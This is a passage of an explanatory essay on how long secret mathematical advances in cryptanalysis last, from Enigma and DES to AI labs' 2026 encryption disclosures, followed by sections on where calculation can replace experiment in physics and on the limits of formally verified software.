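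Suppose one message has A first and F fourth, a second has F first and C fourth, and a third has C first and A fourth. A, F and C then form a closed chain of length three. Rejewski used the theory of permutations, which are rearrangements of a set, to show that the plugboard changes the letters in these chains but never their lengths. With six cables, the plugboard had about 100 billion possible arrangements, but he could now ignore them and consider only the 105,456 combinations of rotor order and position. The bureau spent more than a year cataloging the chain lengths for all of these combinations. After that, it could find most of a day's settings in 10 to 20 minutes.

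The mathematics alone was not enough. A German official had sold French intelligence secret documents, including two months of Enigma settings, and France passed them to Poland. Rejewski later called this material decisive.

The Germans kept changing the machine and its procedures, though they did not know that anyone had broken it. A new part made the catalog useless in 1937, and a new procedure in September 1938 defeated the method behind it. Rejewski responded by designing a codebreaking machine, the bomba. In December 1938 the Germans added two rotors to the set that operators chose from, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles knew how to continue but could not afford ten times as many machines. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland, they gave all their work on the machine to Britain and France.

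Britain worked on a much larger scale, and by 1945 it had about 200 codebreaking machines of a more general design and about 9,000 people at Bletchley Park, its codebreaking center. But it still needed captured material. When German submarines in the Atlantic adopted a fourth rotor in February 1942, Bletchley could not read most of their messages for ten months, until British sailors took codebooks from a sinking submarine.

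Every use of the decrypted messages risked exposing the secret, so the British often arranged a false explanation. If decrypts revealed a convoy's position, the British might fly an aircraft within sight of the convoy before attacking. The German navy investigated its losses several times and concluded that Enigma was secure. A Soviet spy at Bletchley passed decrypts to Moscow, but the Germans never found out. Most people first learned of the codebreaking from books published in 1973 and 1974.

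### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, the British agency that breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, gained almost nothing from a mathematical lead of several years. In 1970 James Ellis showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 Clifford Cocks found a practical scheme in one evening, essentially the one that outside researchers introduced as RSA in 1977. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the key agreement method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

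Computers of the early 1970s were too slow to make public-key cryptography attractive to GCHQ, and the government already had couriers to deliver keys. Secrecy also removed most of the method's value. Public-key cryptography is useful mainly because it lets strangers communicate securely, which requires millions of people to know the method and use compatible software. Kept secret, it offered GCHQ only a slightly cheaper way to distribute keys, which the agency had little need for.

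### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

Another secret from the same period was useful to its holders for much longer. In the early 1970s IBM, with technical advice from the NSA, designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 they had known about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that works on many ciphers.

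The attack compares the encryptions of two messages with a known difference. DES mixes key bits into the message with XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the messages contain 1011 and 0110 and the key bits are 1100. After mixing, the message bits are 0111 and 1010. The XOR of the two messages is 1101 both before and after mixing, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

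DES then passes the bits through lookup tables called S-boxes, which change the difference unpredictably but not quite at random. In one S-box, a certain input difference produces a particular output difference in 8 of 32 cases. An attacker guesses a likely sequence of differences through the cipher, requests encryptions of many pairs of messages until one pair follows the sequence, and uses that pair to deduce part of the key.

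IBM chose S-boxes for DES in which no output difference was more common than 8 in 32, and arranged the wiring so that at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, on average, would affect the difference. An attacker has to predict about 12 rounds, or about 19 S-boxes, so by this estimate a guess is right at most once in 4¹⁹ attempts, or about 275 billion. In practice, the best differential attack on DES needs about 160 trillion chosen messages. Designers who didn't know about differential attacks did far worse. Attackers can break the original four-round version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, with eight chosen messages.

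After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules for DES secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and reduced the US lead over other countries. Some people suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness in DES. Outsiders worked out several of the rules by studying the S-boxes, but they did not start publishing the ideas behind the attack until 1988. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir showed results against a shortened DES in 1989, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990.

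Coppersmith had a personal interest in defending the design, but anyone can check that the S-boxes follow the rules. The NSA has not said how much the secret helped it read foreign messages, so that is harder to judge. The defensive benefit alone was considerable, because the most widely used commercial cipher of its time was already protected when the attack became public.

### Flame

The spyware Flame shows how using a secret can reveal it. Researchers discovered Flame on computers in the Middle East in May 2012. It spread by posing as an update from Microsoft, which required a digital certificate that Windows would accept. Its makers exploited MD5, an old algorithm that reduces any file to a 128-bit fingerprint. Microsoft's system signed only a certificate's fingerprint, so a signature on one certificate was valid for any other with the same fingerprint. The attackers obtained a signature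 on a harmless certificate and copied it to a matching one that let them sign software.

Finding two files with the same MD5 hash by trial takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts. Researchers published much faster methods in 2007 and used one to forge a certificate in 2008. When the cryptographer Marc Stevens studied the forged certificate used by the Flame malware, he found traces of a method that nobody had published. The certificate dated from 2010, so the attackers could use it for about two years. Microsoft blocked the forged certificates within a week of Flame's discovery.

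The attackers' secret method gave them little that the public ones did not already offer. They gained more from Microsoft's slowness in replacing MD5, which was still in one part of its system more than a year after the public forgery.

### What the cases have in common

| Secret | Length of lead | Use | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejewski's Enigma method, 1932 | more than 12 years, with interruptions | reading German military messages | the war ended; books revealed it in 1973–74 |
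| GCHQ's public-key methods, 1970–74 | 2 to 6 years | almost none | academics published the same ideas in 1976–77 |
| Differential cryptanalysis, by 1974 | about 14 to 16 years | strengthening DES; any use against foreign ciphers is secret | academics rediscovered it in 1988–90 |
| Flame's MD5 method, by 2010 | about 2 years | spreading spyware | researchers caught the spyware |

In the two most valuable cases, the holder already had a large organization that could use the result. A military codebreaking service used the Enigma break, and a team about to issue a national standard used differential cryptanalysis. In 1973 GCHQ had better mathematics than the public but no important use for it. The long leads also come from a time when few people outside governments studied ciphers. Academic cryptography grew quickly after 1976, so a similar secret would probably not last as long now as it did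 in the early 1970s, though four cases are too few to measure a trend.

Historians can study a secret only after it comes out. Suppose half of all secret results stay secret for five years and the other half for 60. A historian who looked in 2026 at results from after 1970 would find only the five-year ones and conclude that leads are short. Historians also miss the shortest leads, because an agency has little reason to declassify an idea that somebody else published a month later. Governments also choose what to release, and GCHQ had a reason to claim credit for public-key cryptography. The records can therefore show that leads of more than ten years are possible, but not how common they are.

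### The disclosures of December 2026

On November 30, amid rumors that AI was close to breaking encryption, Anthropic published its theoretical attack on structured lattices. On December 2, three US agencies, including the NSA, said in their joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat in the AI companies' discoveries. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two announcements. Both can be true if the attack is still too expensive for most attackers or if officials expect it to improve. The wording Otto quotes also includes the existing danger from quantum computers in the threat.

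The NSA called for a faster transition, and eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call the same day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, who described such a warning from the NSA as quite rare.

The *Financial Times* reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses other than those in the lattice papers, which many people had assumed the warning referred to. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NCSC added that the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use.

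The companies confirmed this on December 5. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses separately in recent months. The companies reported them to the US government, then consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. They say that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that "bank accounts are not being drained."

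The companies have not named the affected algorithms or said what an attack would cost, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Nobody outside a small group knows whether an attack works at the key sizes in use, or whether any intelligence agency had already found it. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA did not name any companies or algorithms either.

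The NSA's guidance offers only weak clues about whether anyone has secretly broken an algorithm. Matishak and Martin report that the agency asks operators to find and remove several methods, including some that are widely used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The agency does not say that anyone has weakened these methods, and it does not approve any of them for classified and military networks anyway. It also accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. This is some evidence that RSA has not suddenly been broken, but an agency guarding a secret might leave its advice unchanged to avoid revealing which algorithm is weak.

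Because the companies have not said which algorithm is weak, a hospital or bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. The companies also have not said whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve signatures, which Bitcoin relies on. By the afternoon of December 5, Bitcoin's price was more than 25% below its December 1 close. But naming the algorithm would also show attackers where to look, and they already know from the announcement that there is something to find.

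### Reasons to expect short leads

If two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, others may soon do the same. Suppose each capable lab would need two years on average to find a given weakness, with the same chance of success every month. The first finder's average lead would be two years with one rival, one year with two rivals and about ten weeks with ten.

This argument is strongest if both companies found the same weakness, but they have not said whether they did. Two different weaknesses would be weaker evidence of how long either would stay secret, but would suggest that many more remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. If one lab had found four weaknesses and the other three, with two in common, the estimated total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. With no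 overlap, the total would probably be much larger. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but similar AI models may find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same difficult ones.

AI also creates a new way to lose a secret. In 1974, someone who wanted differential cryptanalysis had to steal the idea or think of it. Now they may only need access to the AI model that found an attack, so they can ask it again. The computing for the HAWK attack cost only about $100,000. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened security around their strongest models, and say they are adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Neither measure affects a rival that trains an equally strong model.

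The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, but a weaker one for keeping them secret for long. If adversaries will find them anyway, secrecy mainly delays outside experts who could help with the defense. A short period of secrecy still makes sense if the owners of vulnerable systems use it to replace those systems.

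### Why a short lead can still be valuable

Replacing encryption takes years. The NSA has warned that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). In 2022 the agency was aiming to finish the post-quantum transition by 2035 (Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). The dates have since moved forward.

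| Systems | Target |
|---|---|
| New commercial equipment for US national security systems | must support post-quantum algorithms from January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Google | 2029 |
| Older national security equipment that cannot support the new algorithms | phased out by 2030 |
| Most important civilian federal systems, for agreeing on keys | December 31, 2030 |
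| The same systems, for digital signatures | December 31, 2031 |
| Other civilian federal systems | earlier goal of 2035 |

The rules for national security equipment come from a policy that the NSA (2026) summarized in October. The two civilian dates come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of June 22. The order's text does not contain the 2035 deadline that some news reports attribute to it. The law firm Skadden (2026) explains that 2035 was the previous deadline, which the order moved earlier for the most important parts of the transition.

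Suppose an intelligence agency found a usable attack on January 1, 2027, and a rival found it a year later. The first agency's exclusive advantage would last one year, but both agencies could keep reading messages from a vulnerable system until it changed its encryption. If that happened on the last day of 2030, the first agency would have had four years of leverage.

The agency could also read messages it had stored before finding the attack. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later. If an agency had recorded an embassy's messages since 2017, a single year with the attack could give it access to ten years of them. A document intercepted in December 2026 that must stay secret for ten years is at risk from any attack found before December 2036, even if its owner changes systems the next day.

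Signatures are different from encryption because a forgery is useful only while somebody still accepts that kind of signature. This probably explains why the executive order gives agencies an extra year to replace signatures. The browsers' switch to ML-KEM already makes much web traffic safer than the deadlines suggest, but traffic recorded before the switch is still vulnerable.

The cost of an attack limits how much an attacker can read. Each modern web connection uses a new key, so the attacker may have to repeat the work for every connection. Even a rich agency would have to choose its targets at $1 million per key, but it could search whole archives if each key cost $10 or if most of the computation could be done once and reused for many keys.

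For these reasons, the same weakness is far more valuable to an intelligence agency than to an AI company, which has no archive of foreign messages. The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and it received the December findings before the public knew they existed. There is no public evidence that it has used them to read anyone's messages. But if the findings lead to a practical attack, the agency could still use it against any foreign government that was slow to upgrade after the warning.

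## Deciding where mathematics can stand in for experiment

Unlike ciphers, physical systems vary in how well people can describe them mathematically. For some, scientists know the equations and every number in them, and the only obstacle is solving them. A good enough calculation can then replace a measurement. For others, the law is unknown or contains numbers that someone has to measure, and no calculation can supply what is missing. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram similarly distinguishes finding a system's rules from working out what they imply.

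### Chemistry

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to equations too complicated to solve. The main equation was Schrödinger's, then three years old, which governs the electrons in atoms and molecules.

Describing one electron takes a number for every point in space, and describing N electrons takes one for every combination of N points. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron takes 10³ numbers and the ten electrons of a water molecule take 10³⁰.

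In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that a molecule's lowest energy depends only on how densely its electrons fill each point in space, which brings the count back to 10³ for a molecule of any size. But their theorem does not give the formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists use approximate formulas. Some of the most popular contain constants that their inventors fitted to measured energies, so calculations with them depend on laboratory data even though the physical laws are known.

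The remaining errors matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 changes it by a factor of about 150. Common approximations are often off by that much, so a chemist comparing two catalysts usually has to make both. More accurate methods exist, but the standard one takes about 128 times as much computation when the molecule doubles in size.

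In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network, Skala, to provide a better density formula. They used about 150,000 energies, mostly from the expensive calculations, and reached an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole on small molecules. Calculations had largely replaced laboratory measurements. A prover could push this further, but not to perfection. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that an efficient way to evaluate the exact formula would also solve every problem in NP efficiently, though the molecules chemists care about may be easier than the worst case.

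### Turbulence and plasma

Engineers have the same trouble with turbulent air. The finest eddies become smaller relative to the object as the flow gets faster or the object gets larger, and a direct simulation has to include them all. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, which is speed times size divided by the fluid's viscosity. Simulating a full-size wing therefore takes about a thousand times as much computation as simulating a one-tenth copy at the same speed. Designers instead average out the eddies and use formulas for their overall effect. One common pair of equations contains five constants that engineers set using measurements of simple flows. Such formulas are least reliable when air separates from the wing, as it does near a stall.

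Better formulas could save a lot of money. In *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac (2026) quotes Justin Beroz as saying that a new airplane can take a decade and $30 billion, with physical prototypes and wind tunnels accounting for roughly half of both. Beroz runs a company that specializes in turbulence, so he may be overstating the share. Even if he is right, perfect software would at most halve the time. Chaos is less of an obstacle here than in weather forecasting, because a wing designer needs the average lift and drag, not the path of each eddy.

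In a fusion reactor, magnetic fields have to keep a gas of charged particles hotter than 100 million degrees away from the walls. A full description of the gas needs three coordinates for position and three for velocity. With 100 grid points for each coordinate, that is 10¹² numbers. The particles spiral tightly around the magnetic field lines, so physicists average over the spiral, which removes one coordinate and leaves 10¹⁰ numbers.

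Calculation has already replaced some building in fusion research. The designers of Wendelstein 7-X, a German fusion device with twisted magnets, used computers to choose the shape of its magnetic field. After it started up in 2015, measurements showed that the real field matched the design to better than one part in 100,000. In 2022, without building anything, Matt Landreman and Elizabeth Paul found field shapes that should hold particles far better than earlier designs. Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in 2025 that they would use simulations to search for good ways to run a new reactor, SPARC. But turbulence and impurities from the walls still limit such predictions. Physicists rely partly on a formula fitted to measurements from older machines to forecast how long ITER, the large international reactor, will hold its heat.

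### The search for fluid singularities

The most famous AI results in physics concern whether solutions of the fluid equations can "blow up". A simple example of a blowup is a quantity x that grows at the rate x². If it starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − t) after time t and becomes infinite at t = 1. Fluids have a similar feedback because a flow stretches and strengthens its own vortices, while internal friction weakens them. Mathematicians wanted to know whether friction always prevents a blowup.

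In September 2025, Yongji Wang and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, used neural networks to find blowups in simpler fluid equations. Some were unstable, meaning that the slightest change in the starting flow removes them, so ordinary simulation can almost never find them. In June 2026, Howlett (2026) judged in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* that new results challenged AI's promise in this search and suggested a more human approach.

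OpenAI's September proof for the Navier–Stokes equations used 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The agents completed a human plan. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on a method that adds small, fine ripples to an existing flow. Tao (2026) explains that the flow amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate it, and that these ripples then amplify the next, finer set.

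The outside force in that proof has a very particular form, unlike anything in nature. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three mathematicians soon proved that the method cannot work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said at the time that the prize problem was settled but the main problem was not.

The main problem stayed open for two more months. On November 20, the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, with a Lean version, that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released one for fluids without friction. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the Navier–Stokes strategy. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern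 at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The second step is loosely like showing that 2 has an exact square root between 1.414 and 1.415 because 1.414² is below 2 and 1.415² is above it.

*Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) lists earlier partial results for frictionless fluids, including a blowup by Tarek Elgindi that starts from a flow that is not perfectly smooth and one by Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou that needs a wall around the fluid.

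### Whether the answer changes engineering

Beroz's short answer to Kovac was "not much". The equations treat a fluid as continuous, although it is made of molecules, and the version in the prize problem also assumes the fluid cannot be compressed. Both assumptions fail long before any speed becomes infinite. Engineers also average away the small scales at which a blowup would happen.

It is also unclear whether a real fluid could come near one of these solutions. Zheng (2026), in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*, explains a related construction for frictionless fluids and notes that the construction does not establish whether the blowup survives small changes in the starting flow. Nobody can prepare a flow exactly, so if a tiny change removes the blowup, no experiment will show it.

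Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that the example might at least show the conditions under which the equations are incomplete. But an aircraft maker would gain far more from a better formula for the average effect of turbulence, which the proof does not provide.

### Other AI work with known laws

AI has also derived new consequences of known laws in particle physics. In February 2026 a group of physicists and OpenAI staff published a formula for certain interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had generally assumed that these interactions never happen. The group worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, GPT-5.2 guessed the general formula from them, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in about 12 hours. The theory of gluons was already well tested, so the group could check the formula by calculation alone.

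On textbook-style problems, the best AI models now make few mistakes. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). After they repaired the faulty questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose as high as 94%.

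### Neptune and Vulcan

This kind of mathematical skill helps less when the physical law itself is in doubt. In the 1840s, Uranus was drifting from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, assumed that Newton's law of gravity was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the drift. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that position from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of it.

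Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction. Its point nearest the Sun moves around slightly faster than Newton's law implies, by 43 arcseconds a century in modern figures. In 1859 Le Verrier explained this the same way, by proposing unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. A proof checker would have accepted both calculations, since in each case the unseen body would have produced the observed motion.

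Philosophers call this underdetermination: the available data fit more than one theory. By 1915 Mercury's motion had at least three explanations.

| Explanation of Mercury's motion | Further prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An unseen planet | a dark spot crossing the Sun, or a point of light near it during an eclipse | searchers confirmed neither |
| Gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2 (Asaph Hall, 1894) | the Moon's orbit turns about 140 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law implies | precise work on the Moon's motion ruled it out in 1903 |
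| Mass curves space and time (Einstein, 1915) | starlight passing the Sun's edge bends by 1.75 arcseconds | eclipse expeditions measured about this much in 1919 |

Hall chose his exponent to fit Mercury. Einstein had nothing to adjust. In general relativity the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Multiplied by 415 orbits a century, that is 43. A theory that matches a number it was free to miss deserves more trust than one that somebody tuned, but physicists still wanted the eclipse.

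Astronomers face a similar choice today. Galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter can explain, so either they contain unseen matter or the law of gravity is different at that scale.

### The positron and string theory

Mathematics sometimes does lead to the right law. In 1928 Dirac found an equation for the electron that agreed with both quantum mechanics and special relativity. It had unwanted solutions with negative energy, much as x² = 4 has the solution −2 as well as 2. Dirac took them seriously, but for more than a year he misread them as describing the proton. Other physicists showed that the new particle must have the same mass as the electron, and in 1931 he predicted an "anti-electron", now called the positron. A year later Carl Anderson, who was not looking for it, photographed its track in a detector.

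String theory has gone much longer without data. It replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, and physicists have studied it since 1974 as a possible quantum theory of gravity. Its distinctive effects should appear at energies nearly a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. If a superhuman prover showed that no version of the theory contains the particles we know, physicists could abandon string theory without another experiment. Finding a version that does contain them would settle less, because by a common estimate there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ versions, and one might fit by luck.

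### Three frames of a falling apple

In "That Alien Message" (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would need very little data. He tells of a civilization of very clever people who receive a slow series of images from another universe and work out its physics. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps as less likely than Newton's theory.

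He argues that each yes-or-no fact can halve the number of possible theories, so 20 well-chosen facts are enough to pick one theory out of a million. A single high-definition video frame contains about 50 million bits. People extract very little of that information, and he thinks an ideal reasoner would extract much more.

In a 2023 reply, "Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?", the pseudonymous blogger titotal concluded that it could not. The frames of the falling apple contain plenty of information, but hardly any of it concerns the nature of gravity, and theories much simpler than general relativity fit the frames.

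The arithmetic supports titotal. If the apple's heights in three equally spaced frames are h₁, h₂ and h₃, then h₃ − 2h₂ + h₁ gives its acceleration. That calculation uses all three measurements, leaving none to test whether the acceleration is constant, let alone what causes it. Near the Earth, Einstein's corrections to Newton are at most about one part in a billion, or a nanometer in a fall of one meter, while one pixel covers about a millimeter.

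Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on any reasoner, however intelligent:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under theory A ÷ probability of the data under theory B).

When both theories predict the same pixels, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's literal claim, which was only that the machine would have general relativity under consideration. A strong enough mathematician could list general relativity as a possible law without seeing any frames, but such a list doesn't give anyone much leverage until there is data to choose between the laws on it.

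His broader point, that people use evidence wastefully, has more merit, and its best support is the history of general relativity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Newton's theory of gravity had only one known anomaly before Einstein published his theory, and that most of the evidence for Einstein's theory came afterward.

### The 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a way to test whether a machine could do the same. He suggested training an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). The system would have a good deal of relevant knowledge to draw on.

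| Available by 1911 | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Loránd Eötvös's finding that bodies of different materials fall alike, accurate to about one part in a billion | suggests that gravity and acceleration are closely related |
| Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds a century | a number that a new theory should match |
| The Michelson–Morley experiment (1887) and special relativity (1905) | show that the speed of light does not depend on the observer's motion, which conflicts with Newton's instantaneous gravity |
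| Riemann's curved geometry (1854) and a calculus for it (1900) | the necessary mathematics |
| Einstein's own articles of 1907 and 1911 | state that acceleration mimics gravity, and predict that gravity bends light |

The test in the last row is easier than it sounds. Zahavy divides discovery into deduction, which AI does well, and a "jump" to new assumptions, which he argues language models are structurally unable to make. Einstein made his first big jump in 1907, so a system trained on texts up to 1911 could learn it from them. The system would still have to work out that gravity is curvature, as Einstein did in 1912, and then find the equations. A 1906 cutoff would test Zahavy's claim better.

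Zahavy's account also shows where a prover would have saved time. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed them by about two years. A modern prover would probably have caught it quickly, though astronomers would still have had to wait for a suitable eclipse.

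Early attempts at such tests have mostly failed. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900. When shown an experiment in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it did not develop the idea. Another model, meant to be limited to texts from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some of its sources were misdated.

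These failures are weak evidence about the best AI systems. The largest of the several historical models listed in *A Language Model from 1913* has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. Little text survives from before 1911, so a large one would be hard to train.

Testing a modern model on old discoveries is no substitute, because their outcomes are in its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of moving bodies, and asked which one reinterpreted the facts. The model was right 87% of the time with the names shown and 48% with them hidden, where guessing gives 50%. Even with the names hidden, it got relativity right every time, apparently because it recognized the formula.

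Invented worlds avoid this problem. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems found those laws but produced nothing comparable in real physics, that might be because the remaining theories are too complex or impossible to test. 张 reports a discouraging result in which a model trained on simulated planetary orbits came up with a different wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. But that model was built to predict orbits, and a general reasoning model that can write and test equations might do better.

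### A rule for telling the problems apart

Better mathematics can stand in for experiment if a computer with unlimited speed and memory could answer the question from equations and numbers that people already have. Otherwise, somebody has to measure something, and the useful next step is to identify what to measure.

The rule needs a safeguard, because people can be sure of an equation only under the conditions in which they have tested it. In 1859 Newton's law of gravitation looked as well established as any equation, and its success with Neptune made Le Verrier more confident in applying it to Mercury. But Mercury is much closer to the Sun, where gravity is stronger.

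Many practical problems contain both kinds of question. The imaginary computer could calculate how tightly a drug molecule binds to a given protein, but not whether blocking that protein helps a patient, because nobody has the equations or the data for a whole human body.

Where experiments are unavoidable, mathematics can still reduce their number. Suppose a laboratory weighs four objects on a two-pan balance, and each reading has the same typical error. Weighing the objects one at a time takes four readings and leaves the full error in each result. Weighing all four together, split between the pans in four well-chosen ways, also takes four readings but halves the error in each result. Weighing the objects separately would take 16 readings to reach the same accuracy.

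Better design can only reduce the number of experiments so far, though. A yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the possibilities, so reliably picking one explanation out of 1,000 takes at least ten experiments. Better design also helps find the right explanation only if it is on the list. A perfectly planned search for Vulcan would have shown astronomers sooner that the planet did not exist, but it would not have given them general relativity.

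## Checking whether the proof describes the real system

Engineers who prove that a machine or a program is safe can make the same kind of mistake as the astronomers who calculated Vulcan's position. Their proof has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system meets this specification". Even a flawless proof can be no help if an assumption is false or the specification leaves out something people need.

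### A heater and its thermometer

Suppose a controller must keep a tank of liquid below 100 °C. Once a minute it reads a thermometer, and it switches the heater on if the reading is 95 or less and off otherwise. The heater warms the tank by at most 4 degrees a minute, and the tank never warms up with the heater off. Lean would accept the following argument that a tank starting at 99 or below stays at 99 or below. A minute with the heater on begins at 95 or below, so it ends at 99 or below, and the temperature doesn't rise in a minute with the heater off.

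But the argument uses the thermometer's reading as the tank's temperature. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the heater can come on when the tank is actually at 98 degrees and heat it to 102.

An engineer can repair the theorem by assuming only that the thermometer is never more than 3 degrees off, and lowering the switching point to 92. When the thermometer reads 92, the water in the tank is then at most 95 degrees, so it again stays at 99 or below. A prover could find the right switching point for any size of error, but somebody has to test the thermometer to measure the error, and test it again once scale has built up on the probe.

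### Evidence from verified software

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does only what its specification allows. They described the kernel at three levels of detail, with the C code as the most detailed, and proved that every step at one level matches a permitted step at the level above. Much of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.

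| Part of the project | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, including a prototype | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 2.2 person-years |
| Top-level specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |

The proof covers 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, and no program running on it can take it over with a buffer overflow, a common attack that writes past the end of a block of memory.

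The seL4 team assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code, start-up code and cache handling were correct. According to seL4's website, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program at moderate optimization levels, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, but the start-up code, assembly code and cache handling are still assumed to be correct. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof guarantees that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is easier for people to check because it uses simpler concepts and is a third the length of the code when both are written in the same notation.

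Other researchers have looked for bugs in verified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. A compiler whose version gave a different output from the rest was almost certainly wrong. In three years they reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

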